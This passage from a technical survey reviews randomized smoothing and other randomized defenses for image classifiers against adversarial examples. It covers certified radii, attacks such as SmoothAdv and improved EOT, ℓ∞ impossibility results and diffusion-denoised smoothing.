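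| Noise | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| Uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |

The certified radius cannot exceed r, so certifying a radius of 4.0 requires noise at least 200 times as wide as Cao and Gong's. A total change of 4.0 is still small for an image, because spreading it evenly over 3,072 values changes each by only a third of a brightness level.

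Yang and colleagues also asked which shape of noise region overlaps most with its original position after an attacker shifts it. For uniform noise in a region of fixed volume, the best shape against small perturbations is a Wulff crystal, which is a ball for ℓ2 perturbations and a cube for ℓ1 perturbations. Cao and Gong had therefore chosen the best shape for ℓ1 perturbations, although their cube was far too small and they had not designed their vote for ℓ1 attacks.

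### A certificate for random self-ensemble

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to RSE without retraining. In RSE, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to each CIFAR-10 image and more noise inside the network. The theorem also holds for random base classifiers, so everything after the first noise layer, including the inner noise, can count as the base classifier f, which makes RSE a smoothed classifier. If the top class has probability p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.26. The inner noise affects this radius only by changing p_A.

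RSE averages class probabilities instead of counting votes, but the theorem covers averages too. Suppose that after each pass the system picks a class at random according to the network's probabilities, so that it returns "cat" 70% of the time when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. Over many noise draws, this random classifier returns each class with a frequency equal to that class's average probability, so the average probability can be used as p_A. Lee and colleagues define their classifiers in this general way. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) call averaging probabilities soft smoothing and counting votes hard smoothing.

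The two versions can give different radii for the same network. If every draw gives the true class a probability of 0.9, soft smoothing certifies a radius of 0.26. Counting votes over 100,000 draws would certify 0.76, because every vote would go to the true class.

Liu and colleagues could not have certified much with the number of draws they used. They averaged 50 draws in their main tests and considered ten sufficient in practice. With a failure probability of 0.001, 50 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.23, while ten certify a radius below 0.001. A defender who wanted larger certified radii would have needed many more draws for certification, but not for prediction.

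This retrospective certificate is consistent with what attackers later found. At an average perturbation of 0.21, the C&W attack had succeeded on only about 20% of images. Certifying robustness to a perturbation of that size requires the correct class to win about 85% of the draws, which is plausible for many images after training with noise. But even 100,000 unanimous draws certify a radius of only 0.76, well below the ℓ2 length of 1.7 that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. The theorem is therefore consistent with the 23.5% accuracy that Dong and colleagues measured at that limit.

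### Noise large enough to cost accuracy

Cao and Gong kept their noise small because they aimed to lose no accuracy on clean images and used a network trained without noise. On CIFAR-10, their noise had a standard deviation of about 0.012, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 0.12 to 1, about 10 to 90 times as much.

This made Cohen and colleagues' classifiers less accurate. On CIFAR-10, their smoothed classifiers labelled 83% of clean images correctly at σ = 0.12, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.50 and 47% at 1.00. Cao and Gong's search for r would have ruled out all four noise levels.

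The radius is σ multiplied by Φ⁻¹(p_A), so more noise can increase the radius even if it makes the vote less certain. At σ = 0.5, a vote with p_A = 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.64. At σ = 0.012, even 100,000 unanimous draws certify a radius of less than 0.05. Cohen and colleagues describe the large noise as drowning out the small perturbation. More exactly, the protection depends on the length of the perturbation relative to σ, because only the noise parallel to the perturbation can hide it.

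Training on noisy images makes this much noise usable, because a network that has never seen such images labels them badly. In Byun and colleagues' test, input noise of only σ = 0.02 lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points, and at that noise level no certificate from 100,000 draws can exceed a radius of 0.08. Cohen and colleagues point out that with smoothing, the defender only has to train a network to classify noisy images well, which is a more familiar problem than robust classification.

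### The right attack on a smoothed classifier

The guarantee does not hide g's gradients, and averaging over the noise is still the right way to attack it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, developed such an attack, called SmoothAdv. A count of votes gives no useful gradient, so the attack targets the average of the network's probabilities. In its PGD form, it works as follows:

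1. Draw m noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_m from the defense's Gaussian distribution.
2. Run the network on each noisy image x′ + εᵢ and record pᵢ, the probability it gives the true class.
3. Compute the loss of the average, −log((p₁ + … + p_m)/m), and its gradient with respect to x′.
4. Take a step that raises this loss, project the result back to within the allowed ℓ2 distance of x, and repeat.

Salman and colleagues found that the resulting images also tend to fool the vote.

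This is the loss of the average output, as opposed to the average loss that many EOT attacks maximize. Writing out the gradient shows the difference:

∇(−log((p₁ + … + p_m)/m)) = (p₁∇(−log p₁) + … + p_m∇(−log p_m)) / (p₁ + … + p_m)

The attack weights each draw's loss gradient in proportion to pᵢ, the probability the network gives the true class on that draw. Its gradient therefore comes mainly from draws the network still gets right, and very little comes from draws where the true class already has almost no probability. An attack on the average loss weights all draws equally, so much of its gradient can come from draws the network already misclassifies.

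Cohen and colleagues attacked their own classifier by increasing the average loss over 1,000 noise draws at each of 20 steps, though they acknowledged that this was not the objective an attacker cares about. The attack usually failed even at 1.5 times the certified radius. This is weak evidence that the classifier is much more robust than its certificate guarantees, because an attack with a better objective might have succeeded more often.

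Salman and colleagues tested SmoothAdv on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 steps and between 1 and 128 draws per step. With a single draw, it did worse than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. It became stronger with more draws, with no noticeable gain beyond 128. A few draws had been enough against some earlier defenses, but single-draw gradients probably vary much more with noise this large.

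They also tried an attack that needs no gradients from the network. A result called Stein's lemma gives the gradient of the average probability as

∇E[p(x′ + ε)] = E[(ε/σ²) · p(x′ + ε)]

where p(x′ + ε) is the probability of the true class on a noisy image. The right side uses only the network's outputs, and the formula remains true if the outputs are class labels instead of probabilities. An attacker can therefore estimate the slope of the vote itself, even though the slope of each individual label is zero almost everywhere.

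This attack was weak in practice, which Salman and colleagues attribute to noisy gradient estimates. A rough calculation supports their explanation. When p is close to 1, each term in the average is about √d/σ long, while the true gradient is never longer than 0.40/σ. On CIFAR-10, reducing the error to the size of the largest possible gradient would take about 19,000 draws per step.

### Training on SmoothAdv examples

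Salman and colleagues also used the attack to train better base classifiers. For each training image, they drew up to eight noise vectors and ran SmoothAdv for up to ten steps, using the same noise at every step to make the attack more stable. They then added the same vectors to the resulting adversarial image and trained the network to label the noisy copies correctly. To limit computation on ImageNet, they used one noise vector and one or two steps.

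The certification procedure stayed the same, so any gain had to come from a network that predicts the right class more consistently under noise. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the best network at each radius.

| Training | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
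| Gaussian noise | 61% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv with pre-training and extra unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 37% | 18% |

Adversarial training cannot provide a guarantee about the network it produces, but smoothing can still use it because the theorem holds for any base classifier. Certification then measures how well the training worked. When Salman and colleagues trained the base classifier on ordinary adversarial examples, which target a single network without noise, certified accuracy was noticeably lower at every radius than with SmoothAdv training, though SmoothAdv slightly reduced accuracy on clean images in some cases.

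### Attacks inside and outside the certified radius

No attack can change g's answer inside a correct certified radius, however well it estimates the gradient. If an attack seems to change it, the sampling must have overestimated p_A, which happens with probability at most 0.001 per image at the usual setting. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that allows at most ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects certified accuracy for such errors. For the 500 ImageNet images on which they reported 49%, it gives at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

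The certificate covers only perturbations within the radius, and attacks using larger ones may or may not succeed. For a given perturbation size, g's true accuracy under the best possible attack lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best attack found so far. The earlier defenses had no certified lower bound, so a better attack could reduce their measured accuracy to zero.

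Salman and colleagues' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers under the SmoothAdv attack. Apart from rare sampling errors, the attack therefore found adversarial examples against the older classifiers for more images than could have them against the new ones. SmoothAdv training had made g itself more robust, not just easier to certify.

With a large enough perturbation, an attacker can make a smoothed classifier give almost any answer. Kaur and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet network with σ = 0.5, using gradients averaged over 20 noise draws and ℓ2 perturbations of up to 40. That is about 20 times the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify at this noise level. The altered images resembled the target classes, whereas perturbations of the same size against an ordinary network looked like grainy noise. Kaur and colleagues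 chose this size to study what the gradients look like, so the experiment does not measure how small a successful perturbation could be.

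## What the guarantee costs and how far it reaches

Gaussian smoothing lowers accuracy on clean images, and each certificate takes thousands of forward passes to compute. The certificate covers only perturbations with a small ℓ2 length, which on large images excludes most of the ℓ∞ perturbations that attack studies use. Since 2020, researchers have greatly reduced the loss of accuracy by denoising images before classifying them, but the certificates still exclude most of those ℓ∞ perturbations.

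### Why more noise lowers accuracy

When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1.00, their smoothed classifiers lost 23 percentage points of clean accuracy on ImageNet and 30 on CIFAR-10. One reason is that noise hides detail. At σ = 1, the typical noise on each pixel value is as large as the whole range from black to white. Yang and colleagues point out that arbitrarily wide noise would make the smoothed classifier perfectly robust but useless, because it would give roughly the same answer for every input.

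In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) propose another reason, based on what a network can learn from noisy images. They model a network trained with noise as a weighted vote over the labels of the training images. At any point x, the label of each training image x′ gets a weight equal to the noise density at x − x′, so nearby images count most.

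For every training set of at least three images, there is a threshold noise level below which the vote can reproduce any labelling of the training images and above which some labellings become impossible. In the proof, one image has the label −1 and all the others have +1. Once the combined weight of the others at that image exceeds its own weight, the vote labels it +1, so an image surrounded by another class can lose its label.

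To test this, Gao and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST images with random labels, repeating the experiment 30 times. Without noise, the network memorized every training label. As the noise increased, its training accuracy fell steadily, while test accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing. On four datasets with real labels, clean accuracy fell as σ rose, but the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed.

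The theorem shows how noise can reduce accuracy, but it probably explains little of the loss at the lower noise levels in use. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, the other 49,999 CIFAR-10 training images can outweigh an image only if some of them lie within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.2. Two random CIFAR-10 images are typically more than 15 apart. Cohen and colleagues' classifier was still only 77% accurate at this noise level, so the detail lost to noise seems the more likely cause.

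Gao and colleagues also separated the effect of noisy training from that of the vote. The accuracy of smoothed networks collapsed at a lower σ when they were trained without noise. Networks trained with noise but used without the vote were often about as accurate under attack as smoothed ones, particularly at low noise levels. Much of the measured robustness therefore comes from training, though the vote is what makes the certificate possible.

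### Certifying and predicting

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and much longer for an ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor.

Developers of a working system can measure certified accuracy once on a test set, then answer users with the prediction procedure, which takes much less computation than certifying each image. With 100 draws, it still takes 100 times the computation of an ordinary prediction, and it gives the user a class without a radius.

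If an incoming image has a certified radius of 0.5, then g gives the same answer for every image within that distance. An attacker who started from an original less than 0.5 away therefore cannot have changed the answer, even though the defender never sees the original.

Two methods from 2026 are meant to reduce the computation needed for certificates. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the smoothed class probabilities, then uses a one-time statistical calibration to turn its predictions into radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* treats the network as locally linear and calculates how noise passes through it, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

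These shortcuts change what the guarantee depends on. Cohen and colleagues' procedure limits the chance of a false certificate for each image, whatever the network. Calibration like that in *RRISE* ordinarily limits the share of errors across images similar to the calibration set, and a linear model only approximates the real network.

### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ limit

If an attacker may change every value by up to ε, the perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. Since √d is 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, the limits are as follows, in brightness levels out of 255.

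| Certified ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 0.33 levels |
| 1.0 | 4.6 levels | 0.66 levels |
| 2.0 | 9.2 levels | 1.3 levels |
| 3.0 | 13.8 levels | 2.0 levels |

To cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, a common limit in attack studies, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 14% at the smaller radius of 1.5. PGD adversarial training kept 48.3% accuracy at 8/255 in Dong and colleagues' tests, but there is no proof that a better attack would not lower that figure. On ImageNet, certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 noise draws requires a noise level σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the highest Cohen and colleagues used.

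A better conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ would not certify a larger radius, because the perturbations that Gaussian smoothing can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball, and any ℓ∞ cube larger than the one inscribed in that ball has corners outside it.

### Impossibility results for ℓ∞

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. Three papers from February 2020 showed, under slightly different assumptions, that for ℓ∞ no noise distribution can do much better than Gaussian noise as the input dimension d grows.

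*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the noise on each value is independent and follows the same symmetric distribution. Its worst-case classifier classifies inputs by the sum of all d values, and the attacker adds ε to each one. This shifts the sum by εd, but noise with standard deviation σ spreads it by only σ√d, so the noise can mask the change only if ε is at most around σ/√d. The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters, because the sum of many independent noise values is close to Gaussian.

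For two classes with p_A = 0.99, the bound allows an ℓ∞ radius of at most 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 2.33σ/√d, so no other noise of this kind can certify a radius more than about three times as large. Uniform noise between −r and r does much worse as d grows, because its ℓ∞ radius is below 2r/d.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier, as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, so the noise distribution must overlap sufficiently with a copy of itself shifted by any allowed perturbation. An ℓ∞ cube contains at least d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts, each with a length on the order of ε√d, and the noise has to be wide in all these directions at once.

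The variance of the noise must therefore grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values. For a general ℓp norm with p above 2, it must grow as d^(1−2/p). Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d, as Salman and colleagues had done, gives almost the best ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

Blum and colleagues' bound is more informative about how the required noise grows with d than about how much noise current image sizes require. For ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points for the top class, the constants in the bound require a typical σ of only about 0.6, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs about 18. The proof therefore allows for a better method with a σ between these values, although Kumar and colleagues' result rules out most of that range for independent noise.

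Yang and colleagues also allow the noise to depend on the image. They prove that if a method is accurate and uses only the probability of the correct class, the ℓ∞ radius it certifies is at most a constant divided by √d. Their accuracy condition, which they call very mild, requires that some classifier can distinguish noisy versions of any two images that are at least 1 apart.

For ℓ∞, however, it is stronger than it sounds. Two images that differ in a single value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are at distance 1, and a photograph classifier doesn't need to distinguish them.

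The ℓ∞ radius can stay the same at higher resolutions if images tolerate noise that grows with √d. Cohen and colleagues' argument about resolution implies that they can when the additional pixels are redundant.

The extra pixels in ImageNet images are only partly redundant. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels would shrink an ImageNet image to the size of a CIFAR-10 image and reduce noise of σ = 1 to σ = 0.14. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was 83% accurate at σ = 0.12, but their ImageNet classifier was only 44% accurate at σ = 1. Telling ImageNet's thousand classes apart is harder than telling CIFAR-10's ten apart, and it depends more on fine detail.

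Yang and colleagues suggest two ways around the barrier. A certificate could use more information about the base classifier than one probability, but an existing method that does this is 100 times slower. A certificate could also use the structure of problems with many classes, since their proof covers only two classes. Current methods compare only the two leading classes, so the barrier still applies to them.

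### Settings for certificates and settings against black-box attacks

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, argue that settings that produce large certificates are poor choices for a practical defense. They ran three black-box attacks, HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS, on 200 ImageNet images. These attacks use only the returned class, and each could make up to 2,000 queries. The defender took votes over 10, 50 or 100 draws.

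With an ordinary ResNet-50, noise of σ = 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by 3% and σ = 0.15 lowered it by 12%. The larger noise level did not make the network harder to attack. A network trained on noise, with σ = 0.25, was no more accurate or robust than the ordinary one with σ = 0.15, even though it had larger certified radii. Against the RayS attack, the noise-trained network did worse than an ordinary network with no defense.

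Fewer draws also worked better against all three attacks. Each attack uses a binary search to find a point on the decision boundary, and a vote over ten draws gives inconsistent answers near the boundary. This disrupts HopSkipJump and SurFree most, because they use that point to decide where to search next. Certificates need the opposite settings, with large σ and many draws.

Maho and colleagues also object that a certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, which nobody can compute exactly, while a real system takes a vote over n noisy draws. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure partly answers this, because it either returns g's class or abstains, except with probability at most 0.001. A simple majority vote over ten draws has no such guarantee, and the procedure would abstain at that failure probability even if all ten draws agreed.

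The average perturbations in these attacks were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii, but the certificates are not necessarily that loose. The averages were all above 10, even for the undefended ResNet-50. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5. The black-box attacks therefore stopped far from the nearest adversarial examples.

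A defender of certification can also reply that using few draws helps only against a weak attacker. An attacker with more queries can repeat each one and average the answers, and an attacker with the model's weights does not need the binary search. The certificate covers these attackers too. Maho and colleagues' advice suits a service that reveals only class labels and limits queries, but it gives no reason to expect protection against a white-box attack.

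### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Cohen and colleagues had to train a new network for each noise level. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier. For each draw, the method adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes as much of the noise as it can and classifies the result. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged. The method can also certify an online image-recognition service whose weights are secret.

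The early denoisers were not good enough to match noisy training. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 41% at radius 0.5, close to the 43% from noisy training, but on ImageNet it certified only 33%, compared with 49%.

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise at every level. They used existing models without retraining them, though for CIFAR-10 they also tested a fine-tuned version. Diffusion models expect an image scaled by √α plus noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on the step of the process. The method therefore works as follows:

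1. Find the step at which (1 − α)/α = σ².
2. Add noise of standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √α.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary network.
5. Repeat with new noise and calculate the radius from the votes.

Diffusion models usually generate an image over many steps. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in a single step, which also takes far less computation. They suggest that further steps can only destroy information, because each adds new noise and the model has to invent the missing detail.

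Their ImageNet classifier was 88.6% accurate without noise. With the denoiser, its accuracy was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.50 and 60.0% at σ = 1.00, compared with 67%, 57% and 44% for Cohen and colleagues' networks. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Gaussian noise, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 43% | 22% |
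| Custom denoiser, 2020 | 33% | 14% | 41% | 19% |
| Best specially trained network up to 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 63.4% | 39.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no retraining, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser with fine-tuning, 2022 | – | – | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Much of the gain on ImageNet probably comes from larger networks and additional training data. The classifier had 305 million parameters and the diffusion model 552 million, and the noise-trained networks on ImageNet used no extra data. The advantage also disappears at larger radii. Noise-trained networks did better on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, and on ImageNet they certified up to 23.4% of images at radius 3.0, compared with 13.1% for the diffusion denoiser.

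### Certified accuracy after 2022

Later work has tried to adapt the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image differs from the original by σ times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. At high noise levels, the classifier is therefore given images unlike those it was trained on. They use PGD-like steps to search for the noise that most disrupts classification after denoising, and train the classifier on the results. They report the highest certified ℓ2 accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, surpassing the 2022 figures in the table.

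*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which still uses Carlini and colleagues' method as a baseline, tests voting over repeated denoising runs, whose results vary because each run takes several random steps. Increasing the number of votes from one to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting makes the correct class win more consistently on easy images, which enlarges the certified radius, but it can strengthen a wrong answer on harder ones.

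A denoiser may not be necessary for large classifiers. In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) adapt an existing vision network to noisy images by training additional parameters, about a thousandth as many as a diffusion denoiser has. They report certified accuracies of over 98% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet, but give no radius with these headline figures. A similar network scored 97.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images in Carlini and colleagues' tests, so the 98% figure almost certainly refers to a radius far below 0.5.

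## Randomized defenses without a guarantee since 2019

After 2019, many researchers kept developing randomized defenses without a proof. They made the randomness more varied or put a large generative model in front of the classifier, which made the defenses slow and hard to attack correctly. Stronger white-box attacks later removed most of the accuracy first reported for the best-known defenses. The case for randomness is stronger against attackers who can only query the model.

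### BaRT and its 25 transformations

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many weak transformations instead of using a single simple one such as random resizing or random cropping. Their defense, BaRT, has a pool of 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and colour changes. For each prediction, it picks several at random and applies them in a random order, drawing new settings for each one. Choosing five of the 25 in order gives about 6.4 million possible sequences, before counting the settings.

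Raff and colleagues reported that their defense was 24 times as accurate as adversarial training on ImageNet under attack. This is possible only if the adversarially trained network was less than about 4% accurate. Their tests were more thorough than those of 2017. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they ran FGSM, PGD and an attack that combined EOT with BPDA, using stand-ins for the transformations when computing gradients. They did not test black-box attacks.

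The weak point in Raff and colleagues' attack on BaRT was the small networks they had trained to imitate each transformation. The attack used the gradients of these networks even for transformations that had usable gradients of their own. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) compares this approach with better ones on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 attack steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for this with help from its developers, who could not release their code.

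| Gradient used in the attack | Accuracy of the rebuilt BaRT |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Trained imitations | 52.3% |
| Identity function for every transformation | 36.5% |
| Exact where available, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

The attack did worse when it used the imitations on the backward pass than when it ignored the transformations there. Each pixel in an imitation's output depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so an imitation cannot reproduce a crop that moves pixels across a 224 × 224 image. The imitations' errors also accumulate, because the attack passes the gradient through several imitations in a row.

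### A stronger attack on random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defense of this kind. They used 33 transformations, substituted smooth versions for those without a useful gradient, and searched automatically for the probabilities and strengths that gave the highest accuracy under attack. The defense averages class probabilities over many draws. Standard EOT barely reduced its accuracy on Imagenette, but a new attack lowered it to about 6%.

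| Attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | Imagenette, ℓ∞ limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

All the changes in the new attack were meant to cope with gradients that vary greatly from draw to draw. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* describes three:

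- **The loss.** Standard EOT averages the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is large on some draws and almost zero on others. The new attack averages the network's raw scores and maximizes the gap between the highest wrong score and the true class's score. Its gradients had the lowest variance of the losses tested.
- **The backward pass.** Networks of the ResNet type add each block's output to its unchanged input. The attack gives less weight to the gradient through the block and more to the direct path, which makes the perturbation transfer better between draws.
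- **The optimizer.** Plain PGD forgets the previous gradient at each step. The new attack keeps several running averages of past gradients, some with a longer memory than others, so that it also averages over draws from earlier steps.

None of the changes was enough on its own. The attack also needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, which makes it hard to use in training. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained the defense on examples from a 50-step version, robustness hardly improved on Imagenette. It improved on CIFAR-10 but remained below that of ordinary adversarial training.

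AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, did badly because it usually stops at the first misclassification. Against a random defense, that misclassification may be due to chance, and the model often labels the same image correctly on the next random draw.

### Ordinary PGD without averaging

BaRT was difficult to attack, which suggested that earlier defenses had also required special attack methods. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by repeating published attacks with one random draw per step instead of an average over several. They adjusted only the number and size of the steps.

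| Defense | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detection by added noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

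The result for random resizing is the most striking, since Xie and colleagues had considered it impossible to optimize against all 12,528 patterns. Two hundred gradients, each computed for one random pattern, were enough to defeat the defense, because taking many small steps had much the same effect as averaging gradients over many patterns.

Two rows provide less evidence about randomness. The re-test of stochastic activation pruning used the published attack code, which may still have contained the incorrect implementation of the defense that Dhillon and Carlini later reported. K-winners-take-all is a deterministic network with a jagged loss surface, so the attack used averaging to smooth the gradient.

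Averaging gradients over several noise draws helped when the noise was large. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers smoothed with σ = 0.5, trying to make them predict a particular wrong class within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Using 1,000 gradients in total, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each, compared with 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. At σ = 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for long enough.

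### Training for the randomness removes its protection

A defender who wants more randomness has to train the network on it, or accuracy on clean images falls. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defense. If a network gives the same answer for an image whatever random change the defense makes, it behaves exactly as it would without the defense, and the same adversarial examples fool it.

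They illustrate this with one-dimensional data. Inputs from the classes y = +1 and y = −1 follow Gaussian distributions centred on 1 and −1, both with standard deviation 1. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The defense adds a random value θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which shifts and blurs the input. Training corrects the shift, so the classifier returns the sign of x + θ − 1. A vote over many draws of θ then removes the effect of the blur and returns the sign of x again.

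Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that are still classified correctly under attack. For σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5, their formulas give the following values.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share that stays correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, no training | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
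| Random shift, with training | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random shift, training and vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column rises when the defense is added and falls again as training and voting restore accuracy. But the defense never increases the share of all inputs that are classified correctly under attack. The column rises because the defense makes the classifier get many inputs wrong before any attack, and the column excludes those inputs.

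The proof of the general trade-off covers only this setting, where a vote cannot help because the decision boundary is a single point. Gao and colleagues therefore tested real networks on Imagenette, taking votes over 500 predictions. With BaRT using up to six transformations, training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, a targeted attack was almost impossible before such training and much more effective afterwards.

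The Gaussian result is compatible with the finding that smoothing needs noisy training to certify anything, because the two measure different things. A network that has never seen noisy images may assign most of them to the same few classes, which makes it hard for an attacker to force a chosen class but also makes the network useless as a classifier. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so it rises with training on noise. Gao and colleagues accept that smoothing remains a valid way to certify predictions. In a summary of the work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they report finding no evidence that the other random input transformations protect against white-box attackers.

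### Repeated tries

Randomness can also make a defense worse. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one success. If a prediction from a single random draw is wrong 10% of the time on an image, ten tries have a 65% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. Repetition doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, which gives the same answer every time. A version of the defense with its randomness fixed will misclassify some images that the random version would usually get right, but averaged over all images, the random version does worse as soon as the attacker has a second try.

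Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping the answers into votes. Even though the attacker did not perturb the images, accuracy fell over repeated tries, and it fell fastest for single draws. It still fell slowly for votes over 100 copies, because some images are so close to an even split that the vote varies.

They then asked whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker who optimizes the image. They made three defenses deterministic by using the same random seed for every prediction. Gaussian smoothing was as robust to PGD with fixed noise as with fresh noise once it took a vote over about five noisy copies of the image. Fixing the seed barely affected a defense based on an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks and adjusts it to improve the score. DiffPure, a defense that uses a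 diffusion model, had 67% accuracy under attack with one fixed seed and 88% with fresh noise, but it also reached 88% by alternating between only three seeds.

The DiffPure figures are weak evidence, since 88% is close to the defense's accuracy on clean images and later attacks reduced its accuracy much further. Fixing the seed also makes smoothing lose its certificate if the attacker knows the noise. Lucas and colleagues nonetheless recommend that developers avoid randomness where they can, and otherwise publish a deterministic version for others to test. Evaluators can test such a version by exhaustively searching a small subspace around an image and checking whether PGD misses any adversarial examples found there.

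### When a random choice can help in theory

Choosing randomly between classifiers can help if they fail on different perturbations. Suppose two networks both classify an image correctly, one perturbation fools the first, another fools the second, and no allowed perturbation fools both. An attacker always succeeds if they know which network will answer, but only half the time if the defender picks one at random after receiving the image.

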